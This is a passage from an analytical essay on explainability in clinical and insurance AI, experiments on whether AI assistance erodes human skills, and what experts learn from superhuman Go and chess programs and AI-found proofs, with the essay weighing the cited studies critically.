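His other reasons for wanting explanations include patients' ability to contest a decision and keep control of their lives. But he would still use opaque systems for tasks where people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of reporting whether a patient has the disease. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results she understands. In another Swedish screening study, the software and one radiologist read each mammogram independently, and the patient had further tests if either found something suspicious.

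This solution is limited because an opaque system can also influence a decision by what it leaves out. If the sepsis program fails to suggest the right test, the doctor's explanation of her diagnosis may be clear and still wrong. Buijsman's proposal assumes that doctors will remain able to choose tests themselves, but people who rely on AI may lose such skills.

### A double standard for doctors and machines

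If patients accept treatment from doctors whose judgement is partly opaque, it may seem unfair to demand more of software. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many calls for transparent algorithms reflect this double standard. When people ask a doctor why she chose a treatment, they expect everyday reasons, such as what she believed about the illness and what she was trying to achieve, rather than an account of what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought similar explanations should generally be enough for algorithms.

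Günther and Kasirzadeh replied that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations, and applied their argument to automated transport. An incident that Buijsman mentions shows why cars might be such a case. Tesla's driving software misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed the car down on the motorway. A human driver who made this mistake would correct it as soon as a passenger pointed it out. Tesla's engineers need more than this everyday explanation. They need to know which features of the image caused the error, or they may fix it for the moon while the software still makes the same error with a street lamp.

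A doctor's blind spot affects her own patients, while a flaw in widely used medical software can affect patients in every hospital that has bought it. But researchers can run software on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes, which would be impractical with a doctor. These differences support more testing of software as much as they support more explanation.

Buijsman also questions whether the two standards differ as much as critics suggest. Doctors may be wrong about what caused their decisions, but the reasons they give let colleagues judge whether those decisions make sense. An opaque model that outputs only a probability gives colleagues no reasons to assess.

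### Authorising a system without explaining it

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) develop London's position into a proposal for regulation. They argue that explaining how a system works and authorising its use are separate tasks. A hospital does not need a theory of how a surgeon's mind works to let her operate. It relies on her examinations and supervised practice, and it can monitor her results and withdraw her permission to operate.

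For AI, they propose six conditions:

- An authorisation covers a specific use, not a model in general.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- The organisation monitors the system after release.
- A named party is responsible for it.
- Affected people can obtain reasons and appeal.
- There are rules for withdrawing the system if it fails.

A system that fails any required condition would not receive authorisation, however well it did on the others. Evidence about a model's internal workings could help with several conditions but would not be enough to meet them. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect signs of a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected it. Detecting these signs did not enable the researchers to correct the answers.

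The proposal to replace explanation with external testing requires more testing than American practice yet provides. A system may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients, so it needs monitoring after its release. Konrad and colleagues report a 2024 review of the documents for 692 AI-based medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The documents for only 62 of these devices, or 9 percent, included a prospective study to monitor the device after its release. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without saying so in these documents, but under this proposal regulators could not assume that they do.

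The surgeon analogy is also weak in one respect, because after a patient dies unexpectedly, a hospital can ask the surgeon why she operated as she did, and her answer helps it decide whether she may continue. The fifth condition partly makes up for this by giving affected people reasons as well as an appeal. So Konrad and colleagues do not generally require explanations of the mechanism, but they still require reasons for decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of arguments on both sides, finds strong reasons against letting opaque algorithms act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

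### Rules for software that advises clinicians

American law already distinguishes between advice that a clinician can check and advice that she has to take on trust. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Konrad and colleagues, citing the FDA's guidance, note one condition: health professionals must be able to review the basis of the software's recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images cannot use the exemption.

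A developer can therefore more or less choose between showing clinicians the basis of each recommendation and submitting to the FDA's rules for devices, which may require evidence that the product is safe and effective. This fits London's view fairly well, because it does not keep opaque software out of hospitals. A program that recommends a drug could show its basis by displaying the patient's test results and the medical guideline it applied, without revealing the model's internal workings. It is less clear what a clinician would review if a neural network had found a pattern that no guideline describes.

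In Europe, a clinician's involvement can weaken a patient's claim to an explanation. Ankolekar points out that the GDPR right rarely applies, since a doctor usually makes the final treatment decision. She expects the AI Act to help, but its Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage but not diagnosis in general. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than through Annex III, so the patient with the lung nodule may have no right under either law to learn why the software suspected cancer.

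Ankolekar thinks most patients would not benefit from technical detail. She would tell them what the system recommends, how confident it is, whether it is known to work less well for people like them, and what alternatives they have. A hospital could tell patients all this about an opaque system if someone had tested it properly.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

London's argument assumes that the people who use a system want accurate results for patients. An insurer may have other aims. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, acquired a company called naviHealth and used its program, nH Predict, to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to an investigation by the news site STAT, recounted in Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), managers told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the program's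 predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusals for such care more than doubled after it introduced the program.

Patients and their families sued, alleging that about nine in ten refusals were reversed on appeal but that fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals corrected fewer than two in every 1,000 refusals. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than nine in ten. But Cofone is right that UnitedHealth could have noticed these figures and investigated without knowing how the program worked.

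The program's accuracy may also have been irrelevant. A predicted length of stay based on earlier patients can be right on average but too short for many individuals. And as with the pneumonia model, how long similar patients stayed in care doesn't establish whether a particular patient can safely go home.

The lawsuit now turns on whether nH Predict took over decisions that UnitedHealth had promised to leave to clinical staff. On 9 March 2026, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on:

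- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- policies and staff training for claims at skilled nursing facilities since 2017
- the savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth
- government investigations into the program
- the pay, evaluation and discipline of staff who recommended how long care should last
- the work of the company's internal AI review board

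The company also had to name the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. It received an extra month to produce the tens of thousands of documents, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*.

The court did not require the company to disclose the data, rules and source code of nH Predict or the medical guidelines behind it, because it considered them irrelevant to whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. Cofone praises the order as a sensible middle course between secrecy and full disclosure. It probably is sensible for deciding the contract question, since a memo that tells staff to follow the program would be better evidence than its code. But a patient who wants to know whether the prediction about her was medically sound would need some of the information the court did not require the company to disclose.

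Buijsman describes a health insurer that used AI differently. Its system paid straightforward claims automatically and passed all others to employees, who judged them without seeing any recommendation from the software. Every patient whose claim was refused could get reasons from the employee who had refused it. The insurer could have used a completely opaque model, because it left the model only decisions that no patient would want to contest.

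## Experiments on people who come to depend on AI answers

Doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills that Buijsman's proposal requires of them, and so may anyone else who regularly gets answers from AI. This worry supports an argument against relying on unexplained answers, even correct ones.

### The argument in steps

People first adopt answers that work without knowing why. In a 2019 essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain compared machine learning to a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, but one whose answers "appear to be consistently right". He called the downside of accepting such answers without looking for the theory behind them *intellectual debt*.

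Zittrain's main example was drug discovery. Companies have long found drugs by trial and error, so the leaflet for modafinil, which keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Such debts can be worth taking on, and Zittrain thought only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for this reason. Researchers sometimes find the explanation later. In 1995 they worked out how aspirin relieves pain, which gave them leads for better painkillers. But unexplained drugs can interact in ways that nobody can predict. Ten drugs form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Zittrain feared that machine learning would bring this way of finding answers without explanations to almost every field at once.

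People who can get a reliable answer instantly have little reason to practise finding it themselves, and without practice they may lose the ability to check answers and notice errors. Zittrain mentions students who altered a photo of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image software classified it as guacamole. Anyone can spot that mistake, but only someone with the relevant skill would spot a similar one in a medical scan.

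Finally, control passes to the company that runs the system, which decides what the system recommends, what it costs and when it changes. People who can neither check the system nor manage without it have to accept those decisions. Zittrain compared this to ordinary debt, which gives lenders power over borrowers.

In *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, O'Sullivan (2026) extends the argument to everyday writing. Institutions used to take on intellectual debt deliberately, since they had to acquire a system, fit it into their work and decide what to ask it. Now anyone who asks a chatbot to draft a report may take on a little of it. O'Sullivan is particularly concerned about what happens when an essay or report no longer shows that its author understands the subject.

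*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a Brown University course that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96 percent on a take-home exam. After the professor announced that the final exam would be supervised and in person, many students dropped the class, and the average on the final fell to 49 percent. The final may have been harder, but that probably doesn't account for a 47-point drop.

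O'Sullivan's debt differs from Zittrain's because the missing explanation is available. In 1950 nobody could have told a patient how aspirin worked, but a student who hands in a chatbot's essay on the French Revolution lacks an understanding that her teacher has, and the chatbot would have explained the subject if she had asked. Whether people become dependent is therefore a separate question from whether a lack of explanations makes them so.

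### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested the second step of the argument in three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half of the participants could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, while a control group had no AI at any point. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved the last three problems alone.

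Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and there was no penalty for mistakes, so Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign that someone had given up. The third trial used the same design with reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. The results for the final three problems were:

| Trial | People recruited | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | Effect on solving (*d*) |
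| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were poor at arithmetic could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone on three easy problems before giving anyone the AI. They also gave the control group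 a sidebar showing solutions participants had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost the AI. The gap between the groups in how many problems they solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in how many they skipped could have been due to chance.

A modest effect remained after the researchers fixed the main flaw. It is less clear that the participants lost a skill. They were adults who had presumably learned fractions years earlier, and about ten minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that. The control group had just solved a dozen problems unaided, so it was better warmed up. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel like more effort. They tested people immediately afterwards and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months of use.

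People may also misjudge what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. But results with AI also systematically overstated how well people then did alone, so a teacher or employer who sees only the assisted work may overestimate their ability.

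### Losing a skill and never learning it

The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (Hospital + Healthcare, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of more than 1,400 colonoscopies in Poland. They compared examinations done without AI before its routine introduction with those done without it several months after.

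Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This result is more worrying than the fraction trials because the doctors were experienced and the task was real. However, the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the result may have other causes, such as changes in workload or differences between the patients examined without AI before and after it became available. Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI, so the immediate danger is to patients whose doctor has become used to the software and has to work without it.

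A lack of explanations is an unlikely cause, because when the software marks a growth, the doctor can look at the spot and judge for herself. If her unaided performance did decline, a more plausible reason is that the software had been doing part of the searching for her.

Learners face a different risk, since they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library new to them, and randomly assigned some to work with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, reported that the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, an effect size of about 0.74. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding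 out why code fails. Programmers need this skill to supervise AI-written code, so the result also bears on whether errors go unnoticed.

A similar trial found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Their paper, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that access to AI raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and that most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern in their screen recordings, where developers who delegated the coding learned less than those who engaged with the AI's answers. In both trials, however,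 participants chose how to use the AI.

### The MIT essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the study that attracted the most attention, is much weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. The ChatGPT group had weaker connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. They also remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it.

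In a fourth session, 18 people switched, so those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and the others wrote with it. The former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connectivity, and the researchers called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

That conclusion depends on only about nine people for each direction of the switch. The former ChatGPT users were also writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the people who had never used tools had already practised this three times, so a difference in brain activity is unsurprising. Weaker connectivity during one task also doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise concerns about the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and reproducibility, and recommend a more cautious interpretation. The poor recall is easier to accept, since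 people tend to remember little of a text they didn't write.

### Missing explanations or handing over the work

A duty to explain might prevent people from becoming dependent on AI if the cause is that AI gives no reasons, but it won't help if they become dependent because AI does the work for them and they never read the explanation.

The trials by Liu and colleagues favour the second account, because GPT-5 would have explained any step on request. In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about as many as the control group. The rest, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89 percent.

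The last figure is a reason for caution. People who ignored the AI had done about as well as the control group, which solved 77 percent. They probably did better because they were more able or more determined, and the three easy problems at the start were too crude a test to show it. People who asked for hints may likewise have differed from those who asked for answers. To find out whether the way people use AI matters, researchers have to assign people to use it in different ways.

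Two trials that compared giving students answers with giving them hints had conflicting results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had Turkish high school students practise mathematics with either a general chatbot or a tutor that withheld answers and gave hints based on guidance from teachers. The students with the general chatbot did worse on a later exam without AI. But when Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation did better afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints.

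This may be because Cao's students received the answer as feedback on a task, whereas a student with an ordinary chatbot can get it before trying anything. The quality of the hints may also matter, since teachers contributed to those in Turkey while an AI generated those in Cao's trial.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) found that explanations helped people learn when they had to make the decision themselves. Participants made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice. When they saw both a recommended answer and an explanation, they made better decisions but learned nothing measurable. In a further experiment, some people saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer. They learned more than twice as much as people who got minimal feedback on their choices (0.34 against 0.14 on the researchers' scale). A third group made their own choices first, then got explanations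 as feedback, and learned about as much (0.32). That experiment had 221 participants, and a repetition with 270 gave similar results.

Evidence from schools and universities suggests the same. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied an American online mathematics platform after the release of ChatGPT. Some practice problems were text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others used graphs, which were harder to enter. Students began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. The researchers couldn't see who had used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason why students' time and results on the two kinds of problem would diverge at that point.

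The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review published in November by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, includes these studies. Their repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 offered strong evidence of cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work. Neither use helped consistently, and nobody has yet established whether any gains last.

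However, two studies in the review found no significant benefit from making students try a task before using AI, or from offering help when they seemed to be struggling instead of waiting for them to ask. Another found that an AI tutor for middle school mathematics produced a significant gain only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Students may find it too easy to fake an initial attempt, while getting three answers right in a row takes some practice.

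The studies also don't support a general claim that AI makes people worse at things. Deming reviewed 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones, which was better than he had expected. He now thinks that AI harms learning when students use it instead of thinking, and can help a lot when they think first.

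Deming considered whether researchers might have left unfavourable results unpublished. Among 14 studies registered in advance, nine were positive, almost the same share as in the whole set. This is somewhat reassuring, but 14 studies are too few to rule out a large difference. The field also has a poor record of summarising its evidence. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in statistical summaries of research on AI in education. All of these summaries had reached favourable conclusions.

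### When explanations make errors more convincing

In Liu's trials the AI had the correct solutions, so participants had few errors to catch. Testing the third step of the argument requires trials in which the AI is sometimes wrong.

In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025. Their 308 participants answered factual questions with a model's help, and relied more on its answers, including incorrect ones, when it added supporting details.

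Even a faithful explanation can make a wrong answer more credible. It may accurately state the false premise that led to the answer, and a reader who doesn't know the subject will trust the answer more because it comes with a reason. A duty to explain may therefore not protect users from errors, and it could make the problem worse if companies met it with fluent paragraphs that nobody checks.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both gave people something they could check without already knowing the answer. This fits the earlier experiments that Buijsman cites, in which explanations helped if researchers had designed them to make checking easier. It also fits the medical evidence, since a heat map on an X-ray gives a clinician little to check.

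### Calculators and maps

One reply is that people have always handed skills over to tools. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* points out that writing didn't ruin memory and calculators didn't destroy mathematics. Few people can now do long division quickly, and few drivers could cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map, but most of them have gained more from these tools than they lost.

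The reply is good when the tool is reliable and the lost skill has no other use. A calculator follows publicly known rules and gives the same result tomorrow as today. Its user still needs a rough sense of the answer to catch a mistyped key, but she doesn't need long division for that. A driver with a navigation app soon notices if it has taken her to the wrong street. Either of them could also buy a replacement from another company without relearning anything.

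The case for letting AI do a task is weaker when the skill involved is the basis for learning others. Liu and colleagues argue that children need fractions before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can handle both. An adult who will never study algebra loses little by letting a chatbot add fractions, but a ten-year-old may lose much more. Schools restrict calculators for some work and allow them for other work.

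Chatbots can also take over more of a person's work than calculators can. Someone who uses a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and whether the result makes sense, but she can hand both of those tasks to a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot can also change it overnight, so she can't keep the version she has learned to trust. These differences give some support to the last step of the argument, although none of these experiments tested whether dependence shifts control to AI companies. To test that, researchers would have to follow people for months and see whether they accept higher prices or worse answers because they can no longer manage without the chatbot.

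The reply doesn't hold for people whose job is to check what a machine produces. A tourist can have a chatbot translate a menu without learning the language, but a programmer who reviews AI-written code needs to know why code fails. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers who had learned with AI fell furthest behind in that skill.

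## Go, chess and mathematics: what people learn from systems that surpass them

The participants in those experiments failed to practise or learn skills that other people already had. When a program plays a game better than anyone alive, or proves a theorem that nobody could prove, society as a whole might similarly accept its answers and stop trying to understand the subject, which would add to what Zittrain calls intellectual debt. But experts might also learn from its answers where their own ideas were wrong. The best evidence on this comes from board games, because their records go back decades and a strong program can grade every move.

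### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in a match. People had studied Go for thousands of years, yet one of AlphaGo's moves in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators.

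Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a Go program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning with the chance if the player had made the program's preferred move. Professionals began to play significantly better once superhuman programs existed. They also played more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves were more likely to be good than before. Memorising the program's choices can explain only part of the improvement, since about 60 percent of it came from moves that differed from those choices.

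The timing of the players' improvement suggests that they learned more from seeing a program's analysis than from seeing only its moves. AlphaGo's games showed only where it had placed its stones, and people had to guess the reasons. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, also displayed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning with each, and a predicted continuation of the game. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compares the effects of the two programs on 357 Korean professionals, using about 1.36 million moves from 2014 to 2020. If a player has a 48 percent chance of winning after her own move and would have had 52 percent after Leela Zero's, she is 4 percentage points behind the program. On average, the professionals were 3.5 points behind. This gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory, but it narrowed markedly after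 the release of Leela Zero. The improvement was confined to roughly the first 50 moves by each player.

South Korean men's mandatory military service, which lasts 18 to 24 months, provided a comparison because players in the army had little access to Go programs. Their play showed no clear improvement after Leela Zero came out, while other professionals' play clearly improved. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers could enter a tournament at most about once a month. They therefore lacked practice as well as software, and an improvement would have been harder to detect in so few games.

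The researchers conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning as well as its moves. They use "reasoning" loosely, since Leela Zero never states why a stone belongs in a particular place. But a player could enter her own move, see that it lost her four points, and follow the program's reply to find out what was wrong with it. This resembles a counterfactual explanation that she can request repeatedly. Alternatively, the display may have mattered less than the chance to practise on any position, whereas AlphaGo had left only a limited number of games to study. Under either account, the professionals gained little from a superhuman program's output until they could try out their own ideas on one.

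Go professionals found better openings with AI, but they now choose from far fewer of them. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves of the standard patterns with which professionals open the play in a corner of the board. The pattern that became most popular had almost never occurred before players had access to AI, and its share rose to 18.7 percent. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been 8 to 13 percent for years, and rose to as much as 37 percent. By another of their measures, the chance that two randomly chosen games would share a pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

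The strongest players changed their openings most. In 2021, ten patterns accounted for 67 percent of the openings chosen by the top tenth of professionals and 53 percent of those chosen by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their choices, so it takes great skill to work out why a new pattern is better and how to continue from it. That is plausible, but the records don't show what players understood about the patterns they played. The best players may have changed more simply because they spent more time with the programs.

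Openings are also the easiest part of the game to memorise, because many games begin alike. In a second study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), the same researchers found that moves improved most early in the game, and that players' choices moved closer to the program's suggestions. However, professionals spent less time than before on their opening patterns and more on the later stages, where games diverge and preparation helps little. Even if some had learned the openings by rote, they had more time to think when they had to rely on their own judgement.

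### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Go players had to work out for themselves the reasons for a program's moves. Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford looked for them inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had already found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that humans lacked (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). The details below come from that paper's first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

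AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into thousands of internal numbers. It uses these to calculate which moves look promising and which side is likely to win. A search then follows the promising moves several turns ahead and chooses the best line of play.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line AlphaZero chose and several it rejected, and recorded the network's internal numbers at every step. They then looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that would give the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. Suppose there were only three internal numbers, (4, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) in a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 4 and 1, so the first number alone distinguishes the lines. Schut and colleagues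 treat such a set of weights as a candidate concept. It measures something the chosen line has more of, such as active pieces, though nobody has named it yet.

Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers tested whether each could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A version trained this way improved faster than one trained on random positions. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

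The remaining concepts also had to be new. The researchers compared the network's internal numbers for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those for 17,184 positions from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those in human games. This eliminated 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both stages.

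Finally, the researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

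| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's calculations | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but eleven more correct answers from four people are weak evidence. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may have learned to expect AlphaZero's answer to look unnatural without grasping any particular concept. When the researchers taught concepts to a neural network, they also trained it on random positions to check for general learning, but they ran no such check for the grandmasters. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept, and the researchers concluded that the player had probably not learned the concept.

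The concepts are also hard to put into words. In one puzzle, White is attacking the black king, and most players would continue by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and begins slowly regrouping on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it. They suspect that AlphaZero plays differently because it gives less weight to human rules of thumb, such as keeping valuable pieces and bringing the king to safety.

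The grandmasters saw examples that researchers had selected by looking inside the model, without a stated reason for any move, and they seem to have learned something from them that they could use elsewhere. If a larger study confirms this, an opaque system could add to human knowledge even though nobody can get an explanation from it. The first to benefit would probably be people who already know the subject extremely well, as Choi and colleagues suggest for Go.

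### Proofs that a computer has checked

A grandmaster who adopts AlphaZero's plan must largely trust that it is best, because nobody can calculate every continuation, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the system that found it.

A computer can check a proof if mathematicians write it in a formal language such as Lean, in which every definition and step must be explicit. A small program then accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by one of a few logical rules. This takes no insight, so a proof with a million steps, too many for anyone to keep in mind, can be as certain as a short one.

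Mathematicians faced a similar situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, and used a computer to help rule out each one. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof because they could not check all the cases by hand, and the cases gave no satisfying reason why four colours are enough. Georges Gonthier later had a proof assistant check the whole argument, which dealt with the doubts about its correctness but not with the complaint about the missing reason.

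In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had calculated with the theory for decades and understood a good deal about it, although its foundations were uncertain. The proof provided those foundations, but in mid-November Antipov (2026) wrote in a Russian news report, *OpenAI's neural network has baffled physicists*, that nobody could fully make sense of the proof.

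A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. The committee explained in its fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." For example, someone might define prime numbers in Lean in a way that accidentally includes 1. Lean would then accept correct proofs about numbers that are not quite the primes. According to an earlier statement, the committee was comparing the proof's definitions in early November with the ones that physicists and mathematicians normally use.

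This work was necessary because the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests. Five people who understood the subject found these problems, neither of which the program could have detected. Even the certainty of a computer-checked theorem therefore depends on someone knowing what the theorem should state. If mathematicians lost that understanding, they would find it harder to tell what their proofs were about, even if the proofs were valid.

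The committee now plans meetings to help physicists understand the result. KITP, the Santa Barbara institute where Gross works, says his group's task is to interpret the AI result.

Anthropic's answer to the invariant subspace problem, published in December 2026, is much easier for people to study. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace, because the operation may move points within it but never out of it. For decades they had asked whether every operation of a certain kind (a bounded linear operator) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a generalisation of ordinary space that still has lengths and angles. Anthropic's model Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace.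 *Five pages against a century of research* (Antipov, 2026) stresses that the argument takes up five pages.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how Go Check Yourself, an independent auditor, rebuilt the formal version of the proof and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class. Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed Claude's argument and improved its presentation, so people had understood it before it appeared.

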